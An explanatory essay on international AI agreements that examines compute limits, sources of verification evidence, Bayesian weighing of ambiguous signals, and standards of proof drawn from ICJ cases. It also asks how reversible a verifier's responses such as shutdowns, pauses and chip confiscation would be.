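# Matching evidentiary thresholds to the reversibility of responses in AI agreements

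## AI agreements and the incomplete evidence they would produce

Under proposed international AI agreements, states would limit how they develop artificial intelligence and let others check their compliance. Advocates fear that very capable systems could help terrorists build weapons, upset the balance between rival powers or escape human control, and they doubt that any state will restrain its own development while its rivals continue. No such agreement is in force, but researchers have drafted several in some detail. The drafts share the practical difficulty that a party suspecting cheating will usually have clues well before it has proof.

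One proposal would require stronger evidence for responses that are harder to undo. Partial evidence would justify a reversible measure. A measure is reversible if, after it ends, the inspected state is close to where it would have been without it. A halt in chip shipments or a temporary shutdown might qualify. Punishment would require a formal finding that the state had broken the agreement. Whether this design makes sense depends first on what the agreements would forbid and what evidence they would produce.

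### What the drafts would restrict

A program first trains an AI model by adjusting the model's internal numbers over enormous quantities of data. The finished model then answers requests, a stage called inference. Most draft agreements restrict training, because the size of a training run is a rough proxy for how dangerous the resulting model could be. The usual measure of size is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on a computer, and a typical draft forbids any run above a stated total.

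Those totals differ by as much as a factor of a thousand. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, four of which name a figure. The strictest is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned of extinction from AI. That agreement would prohibit runs above 10^24 FLOP. Of the other three proposals, one sets the limit at 10^25 and two set it at 10^27. Those two would also cap the speed of a computing cluster, which is easier to check because a verifier can enforce much of the rule by counting chips.

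Under MIRI's draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would restrict dangerous AI research as well as the size of training runs, while leaving today's applications available. The coalition would monitor training runs of 10^22 FLOP or more and clusters above 16 H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one H100, a data-center chip made by Nvidia. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten examined, seven include a register of where chips are and two would cap chip production. MIRI's would gather chips into monitored facilities.

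The verifier, the party that checks compliance, could be a rival state or an international body. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) examines the hardest case, in which the United States and China must each confirm that the other is keeping a bilateral deal, even though either could put a great deal of money and skill into cheating.

Nearly all of this literature focuses on computing hardware as the point of control. Chips are physical objects, while data and algorithms are easy to copy and hard to see. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) judge chips the easiest of the three to put under controls that another state can check. Few companies can make them. TSMC of Taiwan fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and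 ASML of the Netherlands is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines. Inspectors at a handful of plants could count new chips as they leave the production line. Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips this way over searching for secret data centers, partly because engineers are learning to spread one training run across many small sites.

Hardware control becomes harder over time because better algorithms reduce the computation that a given capability requires. The limit on computation therefore has to fall, and smaller and smaller sites come to matter. Research is also hard to detect through hardware, since a team can work out a better training method with very few chips. To learn about such work, a verifier will have to rely mostly on information from people.

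### Where diplomacy stands in late 2026

Governments are nowhere near adopting any of these drafts. Presidents Trump and Xi ended their September 2026 summit in Washington without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*). The White House announced a bilateral communication channel for incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", so named because Trump dislikes the term "AI". The Chinese State Council confirmed both in almost the same words, but used "AI"; *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) quotes the two texts. They commit the governments to exchange views and to set up the channel. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear which incidents would be serious enough to use the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other. By November,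 the plan for the dialogue also included sharing testing methods, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026).

The two leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, and Xi called for the technology to stay under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The most concrete result came afterwards, when US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that both presidents wanted a human involved in any major military operation. That rule covers command of weapons but not training runs. In the same week, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), the US Commerce Department further restricted Chinese access to advanced chips, including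 chips that Chinese customers rent in data centers abroad. Washington is already using access to computing as leverage, without an agreement on when it should.

Neither the US nor the Chinese government has shown much interest in binding limits. In September, Leicht and Singer (2026), in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, described Trump as uninterested in slowing development and said Beijing dismissed the idea as fearmongering. Singer thought China's position could change if its companies saw signs of catastrophic risk in their own models, and Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, writes that China's industry is finding it harder to treat safety as a secondary concern. In late November, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), a joint group of Chinese and Western authors, set out three approaches to verification in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, cautioning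 that the mechanisms vary in maturity and need more testing.

### Sources of evidence and their innocent explanations

A verifier has to check that a state uses its declared computing as it says and that it has no undeclared computing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six largely independent layers of evidence: security features inside chips that log their activity, taps on the network between chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Satellite images would supplement them. Any of these sources can produce odd results even when a state has done nothing wrong.

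Power readings are simple to take but hard to interpret. The verifier compares the electricity a site uses with a prediction of what its declared work should need. Baker and colleagues list how to make that prediction as an unsolved research problem. A surplus may come from a hidden training run, but it may also come from a heat wave that increases the cooling load, inefficient software or a badly calibrated meter. Scher and Thiergart doubt that power use alone can distinguish permitted from forbidden work when a state is trying to disguise the forbidden work, although temporary access to the code would help by giving inspectors correctly labeled examples for comparison.

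Network taps monitor the traffic between chips. During training, chips constantly exchange gradients, the corrections a model learns from, which take up far more data than the text a finished model sends to users. Heavy traffic is therefore a possible sign of training. But running one very large model across many machines also produces heavy traffic, as does copying a new version of a model onto thousands of chips.

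When an agreement relies on workload logs, the data center records what its chips have done, the verifier reruns a sample of the entries in a facility that both sides trust, and the operator then argues that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a violation. Servers that crash before writing their records leave gaps in the log even when the operator is honest. Reruns can also produce slightly different model outputs without any cheating, because chips may add the same numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding.

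Satellite images help mainly with undeclared sites. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that 10,000 H100-equivalents draw about 10 megawatts and need cooling equipment that looks out of place on such a small building. They cite a classifier by Joshua Clymer that found every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed every one below. At a tenth of that size, the cooling units resemble those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. Large data centers can also be confused with other facilities. Smelters and paper mills run day and night, and US officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mines, some of them drawing as much as 500 megawatts. Records of who owns the chips narrow the search. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owning company, but Koopmanschap and Barten think further tracing would still leave roughly a million unaccounted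 for. A missing chip could be in a secret cluster or with a small company that nobody has catalogued.

Human sources are the most readily available because they need no new technology, but their value depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. Their accounts may also be wrong. An engineer who sees only part of a project can mistake a permitted test for a forbidden run, some informants have a grudge, and people can contradict themselves in interviews because they misremember.

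Intelligence agencies might learn of an unusual chip purchase or intercept a conversation about a hidden cluster. The purchase could be spare stock, and the cluster could serve a secret military project that the agreement allows. Such reports will be hard for outsiders to check because agencies protect their sources. A refusal to admit inspectors is also ambiguous. Baker and colleagues note that a verifier could presume a violation from a refusal, as in nuclear non-proliferation, but a state with legitimate secrets in the building also has a reason to refuse.

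Better instruments would remove some of this ambiguity, though not soon. Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules on data-center computation today but could after five years of serious effort. Baker and colleagues expect states to be able to get around the chip and sensor layers until research makes substantial progress. An agreement signed in the next year or two would therefore rely heavily on informants, intelligence and immature sensors. Negotiators could leave out whatever they cannot check. According to an article in War on the Rocks, the 1963 test-ban treaty did this by excluding underground nuclear tests, the category that required intrusive inspection. This option is less attractive for AI because covert training, the activity that is hardest to detect, is also the one the agreement is meant to stop.

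### A data center whose readings do not match

Suppose a state has joined an agreement that forbids training runs above 10^26 FLOP, a limit invented for this example that falls between MIRI's figure and the loosest ones. The state declares a data center of 20,000 H100-equivalents, which it says only runs existing models for customers. By Koopmanschap and Barten's ratio, the site would draw roughly 20 megawatts at full load, so nobody disputes that it exists. But its meters record more electricity than the logged work should need, and nobody outside the site knows whether the surplus comes from a training run or a faulty meter.

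How long the verifier can afford to wonder depends on the breakout time, the time a violator needs to get from the first prohibited step to the capability that the agreement is meant to prevent. The term comes from nuclear policy, where it usually refers to the time needed to make enough fissile material for one bomb. If each chip performs 10^15 useful operations per second, the arithmetic for the data center is short:

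- 20,000 chips × 10^15 operations per second = 2 × 10^19 operations per second
- 10^26 ÷ (2 × 10^19) = 5 × 10^6 seconds, or about 58 days

The same site would exceed MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP in about 14 hours, but would need about 19 months to exceed a limit of 10^27 FLOP.

These numbers are rough. The assumed speed is optimistic for an H100, and halving it would double every figure. But the time left to respond could also be shorter, because the unlogged computation may begin weeks before anyone compares the meters with the logs. The site may also have partners, and five such data centers sharing one run could reach 10^26 FLOP in under 12 days.

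The verifier has to weigh this against the time an investigation takes. Someone must test the meters, rerun a sample of the logged work, question the staff and perhaps negotiate for inspectors to enter. Fifty-eight days might be enough if the inspected state cooperates, but inspectors could hardly reach the site in fourteen hours. A stricter limit thus leaves less time to find out whether anyone has broken it, even though it looks safer. This is one reason MIRI's draft relies on continuous monitoring of the chips.

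Koopmanschap and Barten end their analysis at detection and leave open what response should follow. If the verifier of this data center waits for proof, the forbidden model may be finished by the time the proof arrives, and a finished model is a set of files that its owner can copy and hide. If the verifier acts on the mismatch alone, it may cut off thousands of customers and punish a state that complied with the agreement, because of a faulty meter.

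## What an evidentiary threshold is and how evidence adds up

The verifier in the example has a meter reading it cannot explain and several possible responses. An evidentiary threshold is the strength of evidence that an agreement requires before it allows a given response. Negotiators can define it as a probability of violation, a list of agreed indicators, or a procedural event, such as the inspected state leaving a request unanswered.

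### Probabilities, indicators and missed deadlines

Under a probability threshold, a response becomes available once the verifier judges that a violation is, say, 60% likely. This threshold allows any kind of evidence, including kinds the agreement's drafters didn't foresee. It also suits the results that monitoring can produce, since Baker and colleagues expect a verifier's conclusions to be probabilistic in practice, for instance that a state is complying with 90% probability. But someone has to estimate the probability of a violation, because no instrument measures it directly, and two governments that distrust each other will reach different estimates from the same readings.

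A list of indicators replaces the estimate with observations that the parties have named in advance. For example, the threshold might be met when a site's electricity use exceeds the predicted amount by more than 10% for seven days in a row. Inspectors can check this without judging the state's intentions. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes a hypothetical agreement in which the United States and China declare large training runs beforehand and settle in advance what counts as a significant breach and what follows from one. The drawback of a list is that a state planning a secret run would also know the threshold and would try to stay below it, for example by keeping its excess electricity use at 9%.

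Procedural events are the easiest to establish, since the verifier only has to show that a deadline passed without a reply. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda and McKeon, 2026) describes how this works in nuclear safeguards, the checks the International Atomic Energy Agency uses to confirm that civilian nuclear material stays in civilian use. A state that fails to submit to safeguards is in noncompliance for that reason alone. Under an arms control treaty, by contrast, the parties have to judge whether the behavior they observe fits the agreed limits. An AI agreement could follow the safeguards model and define a refusal to cooperate as a procedural violation, an option that Baker and colleagues mention. The verifier would then not have to decide what the refusal conceals. However, a missed deadline reveals little about training, and a state that meets every deadline can still cheat.

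### Burden of proof, gravity and detection rate

The burden of proof determines who must produce the evidence, while the threshold determines how much evidence is enough. The International Court of Justice's November 2026 genocide judgment in *The Gambia v. Myanmar* has separate headings for the burden of proof, the standard of proof and Myanmar's failure to cooperate. In the data center example, if nobody can explain the surplus electricity, the site keeps running when the burden lies with the verifier, but the missing explanation counts against the inspected state when the burden lies there. Shifting the burden can therefore matter more than moving the threshold, especially when a state has to show that something does not exist. One hidden cluster disproves a state's claim that it has none, but no single inspection can prove that claim, an asymmetry that Harack and colleagues list among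 the challenges of verification.

The gravity of a charge is how bad the violation would be if it had happened. A training run at ten times the limit is much graver than a late declaration, yet the evidence for the late declaration will often be far stronger. Negotiators can require more evidence for graver charges, but they have to write that rule into the agreement.

The detection rate is the share of actual violations that the monitoring system picks up. It depends on sensors, informants and inspectors, whereas the threshold is a political choice about how to treat what they report. The 1963 test-ban talks illustrate the difference. Seismologists could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake. Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year, and Washington asked for seven. Daley points out that neither number came from a technical expert. Each reflected how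 much remaining uncertainty that government thought it should accept.

Technical assumptions can change a threshold's effect even if its wording stays the same. To convert electricity readings into computation, a verifier must assume how efficiently the chips are working. If it assumes high efficiency, a cheat cannot hide computation by claiming that its software is inefficient, but Baker and colleagues warn that honest operators may then be unable to account for all the computation attributed to them. Training commonly achieves around half of the chips' theoretical maximum, so a verifier that assumed the full maximum would conclude that about half of an honest site's computation was missing. Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier assume the best efficiency operators can achieve in practice, and perhaps help them reach it.

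### Verbal grades of proof

Diplomats and lawyers seldom write evidentiary thresholds into treaties as percentages. They prefer to express them in words, and a draft AI agreement might use four levels: credible information, more likely than not, clear and convincing, and conclusive.

Credible information comes from a believable source and would matter if true, although an innocent explanation may still be more likely. The closest legal concept is prima facie evidence, which, according to *Consistency in the ICJ's Approach to the Standard of Proof* (2022), shifts the duty of producing evidence to the other side. "More likely than not" means a probability above 50%. Lawyers also use the term "preponderance of evidence", meaning that one party's evidence has greater probative value than the other's. Clear and convincing evidence is somewhere above that. Conclusive evidence is close to certainty,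 as is proof beyond reasonable doubt in a criminal trial.

Only the standard "more likely than not" corresponds to a definite number. If a verifier puts the probability of a violation at 77%, one government could call the evidence clear and convincing while another insists that the phrase means at least 90%, and both could be sincere. International practice offers little help, because tribunals that hear disputes between states apply these standards less formally than domestic courts do. Even if the parties agreed on a number, they could still disagree about whether the evidence reaches it.

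### Graver charges before the International Court of Justice

The International Court of Justice, the United Nations court for disputes between governments, has the longest record of states arguing over such standards. In October 1946, two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel, and 44 crew members died. Britain brought charges of differing gravity to the court. It suggested that Albania had laid the mines itself, and argued that Albania had colluded with Yugoslavia to have them laid, or at the very least must have known about them.

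For the collusion charge, Britain relied mainly on a naval officer who had seen men loading mines onto two Yugoslav ships shortly before the explosions. The International Court of Justice (1949) ruled that a charge of "such exceptional gravity" required more certainty than this evidence provided. Britain won on the charge that Albania knew of the minelaying, although it had no direct evidence. The Court inferred this knowledge by combining two groups of facts. Albania had watched the channel so closely that its guns had fired toward British cruisers that May, and it later protested against British minesweeping but never against the minelaying. The Court's experts also estimated that laying the mines would have taken at least two hours, within sight of Albanian lookout posts. When they tested this on a moonless night, observers at one post both saw and heard a blacked-out boat.

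The Court required strict proof of knowledge as well as of collusion. It accepted inferences about knowledge only if they left "no room for reasonable doubt", and Britain succeeded on that charge because its facts were better.

In the same judgment, the Court treated the burden of proof separately from the threshold. Albania's control over its waters did not show that it knew about the mines, and did not shift the burden of proof. But because a state that controls a territory also controls the evidence there, the Court allowed the other side to rely more freely on circumstantial evidence. It also said that a government may have to explain what happened on its territory and cannot simply reply that it does not know. By that reasoning, a suspicious data center on a state's soil would prove nothing by itself, but a verifier could demand an explanation and build a case from meter readings and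 testimony.

The Court tied the standard of proof to the gravity of the charge more explicitly when Bosnia sued Serbia for genocide. The International Court of Justice's *Summary of the Judgment of 26 February 2007* (2007) records that Bosnia needed "fully conclusive" evidence to prove genocide, and a high level of certainty appropriate to the seriousness of the allegation to prove that Serbia had failed to prevent or punish it. The Court also applied the standard to each element of the charge. It found overwhelming evidence of mass killings in many parts of Bosnia, but conclusive evidence of an intent to destroy the group only at Srebrenica. The burden of proof stayed with Bosnia even though Serbia withheld the full text of some documents. An AI verifier could similarly have conclusive evidence of unlogged computation but only weak evidence that the computation was training.

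In 2003, Judge Rosalyn Higgins described a general agreement that graver charges require more confidence in the evidence. It remains unclear how grave a charge must be before a higher standard of proof applies.

The November judgment on Myanmar shows how differently judges can apply the same evidentiary standard. Marko Milanovic writes in *Did the Court Change its Approach to Defining or Proving Genocidal Intent* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that the Court reaffirmed the requirement of fully conclusive evidence. It was somewhat cautious about the findings of one UN mission, which had needed only "reasonable grounds to believe" them, and gave considerable weight to a second UN body that had collected evidence to the criminal standard. The judges found by nine votes to six that Myanmar had committed genocide. In *Gambia v. Myanmar* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), Milanovic traces the split mainly to the handling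 of evidence. The majority kept the wording of the earlier cases, and the dissenters accused it of applying that wording more flexibly. Klamberg, in *The Only Reasonable Inference* (2026), likewise finds that the judges disagreed over which inferences the evidence permitted, and argues that courts need a method for testing whether the evidence supports alternative explanations. The verifier of the data center may have 58 days, whereas these fifteen judges were interpreting settled language in a case that had begun in 2019.

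### Combining signals with Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule is the standard way to weigh a piece of evidence against its innocent explanations. It is simplest with odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. The verifier starts from the odds of a violation before seeing the evidence. It then multiplies them by the likelihood ratio, which compares how often such evidence appears when there is a violation with how often it appears when there is none:

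odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

Every input below is invented, since nobody has measured these rates for AI monitoring. Suppose that 2% of site checks coincide with a violation. A power mismatch appears in 80% of violations and 5% of innocent cases. An independent whistleblower report is ten times likelier if there is a violation, and so is a refused inspection. The calculation for a site that shows all of these signals runs as follows:

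- Before any signal: 0.02 ÷ 0.98 = odds of about 0.020, a probability of 2%.
- After the power mismatch: 0.0204 × (80 ÷ 5) = odds of about 0.33, a probability of about 25%.
- After the whistleblower report: 0.327 × 10 = odds of about 3.3, a probability of about 77%.
- After the refused inspection: 3.27 × 10 = odds of about 33, a probability of about 97%.

An alarm from a meter that catches 80% of violations justifies only 25% confidence here, which is less than many people would expect. The figure is low because innocent sites outnumber violators by 49 to 1, so even a small error rate among them produces most of the alarms.

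The result also depends heavily on the starting probability, which rival governments are most likely to disagree about. A government that began at 10% would put the probability at 64% after the mismatch alone, and one that began at 0.1% would put it below 2%. With a threshold of "more likely than not", only the first would consider itself entitled to act. Further evidence narrows the gap, and after all three signals the two governments would be at about 99% and 62%. A probability threshold therefore works best when the evidence is strong. When it is weaker, the parties would do better to agree on indicators, or at least on the starting probability.

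Evidence can also reduce suspicion. Baker and colleagues propose following up an ambiguous finding with a focused investigation of the suspect site. Suppose such an investigation turns up further signs in 70% of violations and 5% of innocent cases. If an investigation prompted by the power mismatch finds nothing, the likelihood ratio is 30 ÷ 95, or about 0.32, and the probability of a violation falls from 25% to 9%. A superficial investigation would barely change the probability, because it would usually find nothing whether or not there was a violation.

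The likelihood ratio for a whistleblower's report depends on the rules for whistleblowing. Baker and colleagues warn that financial rewards could encourage employees to make false allegations, and suggest paying only for independently confirmed reports. If rewards doubled the number of false reports and left true ones unchanged, the likelihood ratio would fall from 10 to 5, and the probability after the mismatch and the report would be 62% instead of 77%. The possibility that a rival has planted the report lowers the ratio further.

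### Signals that share a cause

Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the signals are independent. Among violators, sites that show one signal must be no more likely than other sites to show another, and the same must hold among innocent sites. Real signals often won't be independent. Suppose the whistleblower is an engineer who noticed the same odd meter reading and concluded that a secret run must be under way. The report then adds no new evidence, so the probability stays at 25%. A refused inspection would raise it to 77%, well short of the 97% that independent signals would give.

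A shared innocent cause is harder to spot. A secret military project that the agreement permits could use unlogged electricity, alarm an employee who knows only part of the story, and give the state a good reason to keep inspectors out. Suppose that 1% of innocent sites host such a project and that it produces each signal as often as a violation does. Of 10,000 site checks, 200 would fall on violators and 98 on permitted projects. The remaining innocent sites would almost never show all three signals, so a verifier that saw all three would almost certainly be checking either a violator or a permitted project. The probability of a violation would be about 66%, and no number of additional signals of the same sort could raise it above 67%. To be more certain, the verifier would need evidence that distinguishes the project from forbidden training, such as a code review by an inspector whom both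 sides trust.

This limits how much reassurance many monitoring systems can provide. Harack and colleagues consider every verification tool imperfect and recommend combining tools so that one covers another's weaknesses. Baker and colleagues describe six layers, and a full version of any one could verify compliance without the others. This redundancy helps against a cheat who has defeated one layer, but a single innocent cause can still set off several layers together. Before multiplying the evidence from each signal, the verifier has to consider what besides a violation could have produced all of them.

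### Counting errors over a year

The probabilities above describe one site, but an agreement would apply the same threshold repeatedly, and its negotiators would want to know how many mistakes to expect. Suppose the verifier checks each of 200 sites every quarter, for a total of 800 checks a year. At the invented rate of 2%, a violation is under way in 16 of them and the other 784 are innocent. Suppose also that whistleblowers come forward in 30% of violations and 3% of innocent cases, the ten-to-one ratio used earlier, and that their reports are independent of the meters.

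| Evidence required for an alarm | Violations caught, of 16 | False alarms, of 784 | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power mismatch or whistleblower report | about 14 | about 62 | 18% |
| Power mismatch | about 13 | about 39 | 25% |
| Power mismatch and whistleblower report | about 4 | about 1 | 77% |

Requiring both signals removes nearly all the false alarms, but the verifier then misses 12 violations instead of 3. Most violations produce no whistleblower, and in those cases the verifier can't act on the meter readings alone. Better monitoring, such as meters that cause fewer mismatches at innocent sites, could reduce both false alarms and missed violations. But with the same instruments and informants, a stricter threshold means fewer false alarms and more missed violations.

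Sixteen violations a year would suggest that the agreement was already failing. If only one check in a thousand coincided with a violation, the verifier could expect less than one real case a year, while the meters would still produce about 40 false alarms. As violations become rarer, a larger share of alarms are false. Whether the parties can accept 40 false alarms a year depends on the response each one triggers. Answering a letter that asks for an explanation takes the inspected state a few days of staff time, but an order to switch off 20,000 chips cuts off its customers.

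## What makes a response reversible

A measure is reversible only if undoing it leaves the inspected state close to where it would have been without the measure. A verifier that has ordered 20,000 chips off because of a faulty meter can order them back on as soon as someone finds the fault, but restoring the power may not put the state in that position.

### The order, the equipment and the consequences

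When a government calls a measure reversible, it could mean that the verifier can withdraw the order, that the operator can return the equipment to its earlier condition, or that someone can undo what the measure caused. The order to shut down the data center is fully reversible, because the verifier can withdraw it with one message. The physical change is almost fully reversible, because the chips take longer to restart but should work as before. The consequences are only partly reversible, because some customers will have signed contracts with another provider and will be harder to win back.

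International lawyers face a similar problem when deciding what a state owes after breaking a rule. The International Law Commission (2007), a United Nations body of legal experts, describes two definitions of restitution, the duty to put things back. The narrower definition requires the state to restore the situation that existed before the wrongful act, while the wider one requires it to create the situation that would have existed without the act. A government that seizes a ship and returns it undamaged a year later has met only the narrower definition, since the owner has lost a year's income. The Commission chose the narrower definition, partly because it avoids a hypothetical inquiry, and left compensation to cover the remaining losses.

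The wider definition is the better test for AI agreements, because a state competing with others will care about where it would have been without the response. However, this test requires the hypothetical inquiry that the Commission wanted to avoid. Two governments can easily agree on what a data center looked like the day before a shutdown and still disagree about what its owner would have achieved in the following two months.

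### Mild, temporary and proportionate measures

A response that does little harm while it lasts can still be irreversible. Baker and colleagues list possible responses to ambiguous evidence in increasing order of escalation. They place more intrusive inspection, which could include letting the verifier read the inspected state's code, below a shutdown of its computing clusters. Reading code doesn't stop any chips or drive away customers, but if the code contains a valuable training method, the inspectors cannot unlearn it. Shutting down the whole site for an hour is more disruptive at the time but has much less lasting effect.

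A measure is temporary if it stays in force for a limited time, but its effects can last after it ends. For example, if the verifier holds back chip deliveries for 30 days, a small cloud company that borrowed money to buy those chips could go bankrupt in the third week, and it would still be bankrupt when the hold ended.

Proportionality, unlike reversibility, concerns the size of the response compared with the wrong that prompted it. Shutting down every data center in a country over a declaration that arrived one day late would be disproportionate, even if power returned within the hour and nobody suffered lasting harm. Destroying a cluster that had trained a forbidden model might be proportionate, even though the destruction would be permanent. Proportionality is also hard to judge on partial evidence, because the verifier does not yet know whether any wrong occurred.

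### What Article 49 requires

In 2001 the Commission adopted a set of articles on state responsibility, which cover what follows when a state breaks its international obligations. Several concern countermeasures, which are steps that would normally be unlawful, such as withholding goods promised by a treaty, but that a state takes to make another state stop a violation or repair the damage. The articles are not a treaty, but tribunals rely on them. In 2007 a tribunal in a trade dispute with Mexico treated the International Court of Justice's position on countermeasures, which the articles confirm, as an authoritative statement of customary law.

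Under Article 49, a state must, as far as possible, choose countermeasures that "permit the resumption of performance of the obligations in question". *Countermeasures*, which prints the articles with the Commission's commentary, traces this wording to a rule that a state must not do anything while a treaty is suspended that would prevent the treaty from coming back into force. If several lawful countermeasures would work, the state should take one that it can reverse.

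The duty is "not absolute", because some countermeasures cannot be fully reversed. In the commentary's example, a state withholds a notice that it owes before some activity, and sending the notice afterwards is useless. That harm may be minor, but inflicting irreparable damage is more serious and, according to the commentary, could amount to punishment, which is not a permitted purpose of countermeasures. The Commission's distinction between reversible pressure and punishment is much the same as the one in the proposal for AI agreements.

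Article 49 is a weaker test than the wider definition of reversibility because it deals mainly with legal obligations. A state that withholds promised chips for a year and then resumes deliveries has resumed performing its obligation, whatever the buyer lost in the meantime. The commentary rules out creating new situations that nobody can rectify, but it allows for the possibility that companies may lose business or go bankrupt as a side effect.

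The article also doesn't generally permit states to act on partial evidence. A countermeasure is lawful only if the other state has committed a violation, and a state that relies on its own assessment does so at its own risk. If the verifier withholds chips that it owes and the meter turns out to be faulty, the verifier may have broken the law itself, however quickly it resumes deliveries. Negotiators can avoid this by writing the permission into the agreement, because the Commission's rules give way to special rules that states agree among themselves. The problem also doesn't arise if the response is merely unfriendly and breaks no obligation, such as an embargo on chips that no treaty requires the state to supply.

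### The dam on the Danube

The International Court of Justice's *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros Project (Hungary/Slovakia)* (1997) shows how hard it is to apply reversibility to a large engineering project. In 1977 Hungary and Czechoslovakia agreed to build a joint system of dams and locks on the Danube. In 1989 Hungary suspended its part of the work, citing environmental dangers, and later abandoned it. Czechoslovakia, which had almost finished the power station at Gabčíkovo, designed a substitute scheme that needed only its own territory. It called the scheme a "provisional solution" and began building in November 1991. In October 1992 it dammed the river and diverted 80 to 90 percent of the water into the canal that fed the power station.

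The Court treated the building work and the damming differently. It found that, until October 1992, Czechoslovakia had only carried out works that it could still have abandoned if the two governments had reached an agreement. Those works did not predetermine the final decision, so they were lawful. That April, the Czechoslovak prime minister had similarly written to his Hungarian counterpart that there was still time to settle the dispute before the damming.

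Czechoslovakia diverted a shared river, taking control of it and depriving Hungary of its fair share of the water. The Court found the diversion unlawful because it was disproportionate. The Court also said that a countermeasure must be reversible, but it did not decide whether this one was, because the finding on proportionality had already settled the case against it.

Two judges disagreed about whether the same dam was reversible. *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Vereshchetin* (1997) treats the diversion as reversible when it began. It quotes independent experts who reported a month after the damming that the structures, apart from some underground parts, could in theory be removed for 30 percent or more of what they had cost to build. *Separate Opinion of Judge Bedjaoui* (1997) calls the scheme a "definitive, irreversible breach" of the treaty. Bedjaoui thought it unrealistic to suppose that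 Czechoslovakia would have abandoned the works even during construction, since by then neither government was willing to change its position.

Vereshchetin argues largely from what engineers could do, and Bedjaoui from what a government would do. Both matter for an AI agreement, because a verifier may be able to return confiscated chips and still refuse, especially if it has found a use for them.

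The case reached the Court in July 1993, and the judgment came more than four years later. By then the power station had been running for nearly five years, and Slovakia, which had taken over the project when Czechoslovakia split up, depended on the diverted water to run it. The Court declined to order the dam demolished, because the existing structures could serve the aims of the treaty. It said that a ruling that would have been correct in 1989 or 1992 could be a miscarriage of justice in 1997. The region had adapted to the dam, although the structure itself had become no harder to remove.

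### Hard cases for AI agreements

*A 60-day pause in a close race.* Baker and colleagues would reserve precautionary pauses for extreme cases and warn that they could cause large losses. For a state in a close race, the main loss may be time. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States stopped AI development alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. On that estimate, a 60-day pause would use up a third of the American lead. A state that was only 60 days ahead would lose its whole lead. The chips would be undamaged and the researchers would still have all their work, so the pause would be reversible under the narrower definition of restitution, but it would not be reversible under the wider one. Compensation would not help much unless the money could buy faster progress. The loss would be smaller if the agreement held both states to the same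 training limit, because the rival could then make less progress during the pause.

*A training run with and without a checkpoint.* A checkpoint is a saved copy of a partly trained model and the information needed to resume training it. Suppose the data center had declared a permitted training run, and the verifier stops it on day 40. If the last checkpoint is three hours old, the operator has to repeat three hours of work on 20,000 chips, or 60,000 chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, a price that Baker and colleagues use for an H100, that costs $120,000. Without a checkpoint, the operator loses 19.2 million chip-hours, worth about $38 million, and needs another 40 days to catch up.

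The verifier could avoid most of this loss by giving the operator a few minutes to save a checkpoint before the power goes off. But if the run is forbidden, the operator could copy the checkpoint and continue the run elsewhere. One solution would be to seal the checkpoint in storage that neither side can open alone, and return it only if the operator is cleared after the investigation.

Some chips contain fuses, tiny electrical links that a strong current can permanently break. If the verifier disables chips by burning these fuses, withdrawing the order won't restore them. Under the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility, compensation replaces restitution when the property no longer exists. After the Corfu Channel judgment, for example, the International Court of Justice awarded Britain £700,087 for a destroyer, the cost of replacing the ship at the time of its loss.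 Money is an adequate substitute for burned chips only if the inspected state can buy new ones. If delivery takes a year, or the same dispute has also stopped its chip imports, the state also loses the computing it would have done in the meantime.

*Confiscated hardware.* A verifier can return confiscated chips if it has kept them sealed in a warehouse, but the owner will have lost the use of them, and they will be worth less because newer chips have come out. International tribunals can award compensation for some of these losses. When Guinea wrongfully detained the *Saiga*, a ship registered in Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, a tribunal awarded $2,123,357 plus interest for losses that included repairs, missed charter income and the detention of the crew. It rejected a claim for lost registration fees for lack of evidence. A state whose chips were in storage might also struggle to prove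 what it would have earned.

Returning the chips becomes much harder once other people have an interest in them. In a dispute over forests in Central Rhodopia, a tribunal refused to order their return, partly because the forests' condition had changed and outsiders had acquired rights to them. Chips that the verifier has sold, or installed in its own data centers, would raise the same difficulty. The owner also might not want the chips back, because a rival that has held them for months could have tampered with them in ways that are hard to detect. Sealed storage under joint guard would reduce the risk of tampering.

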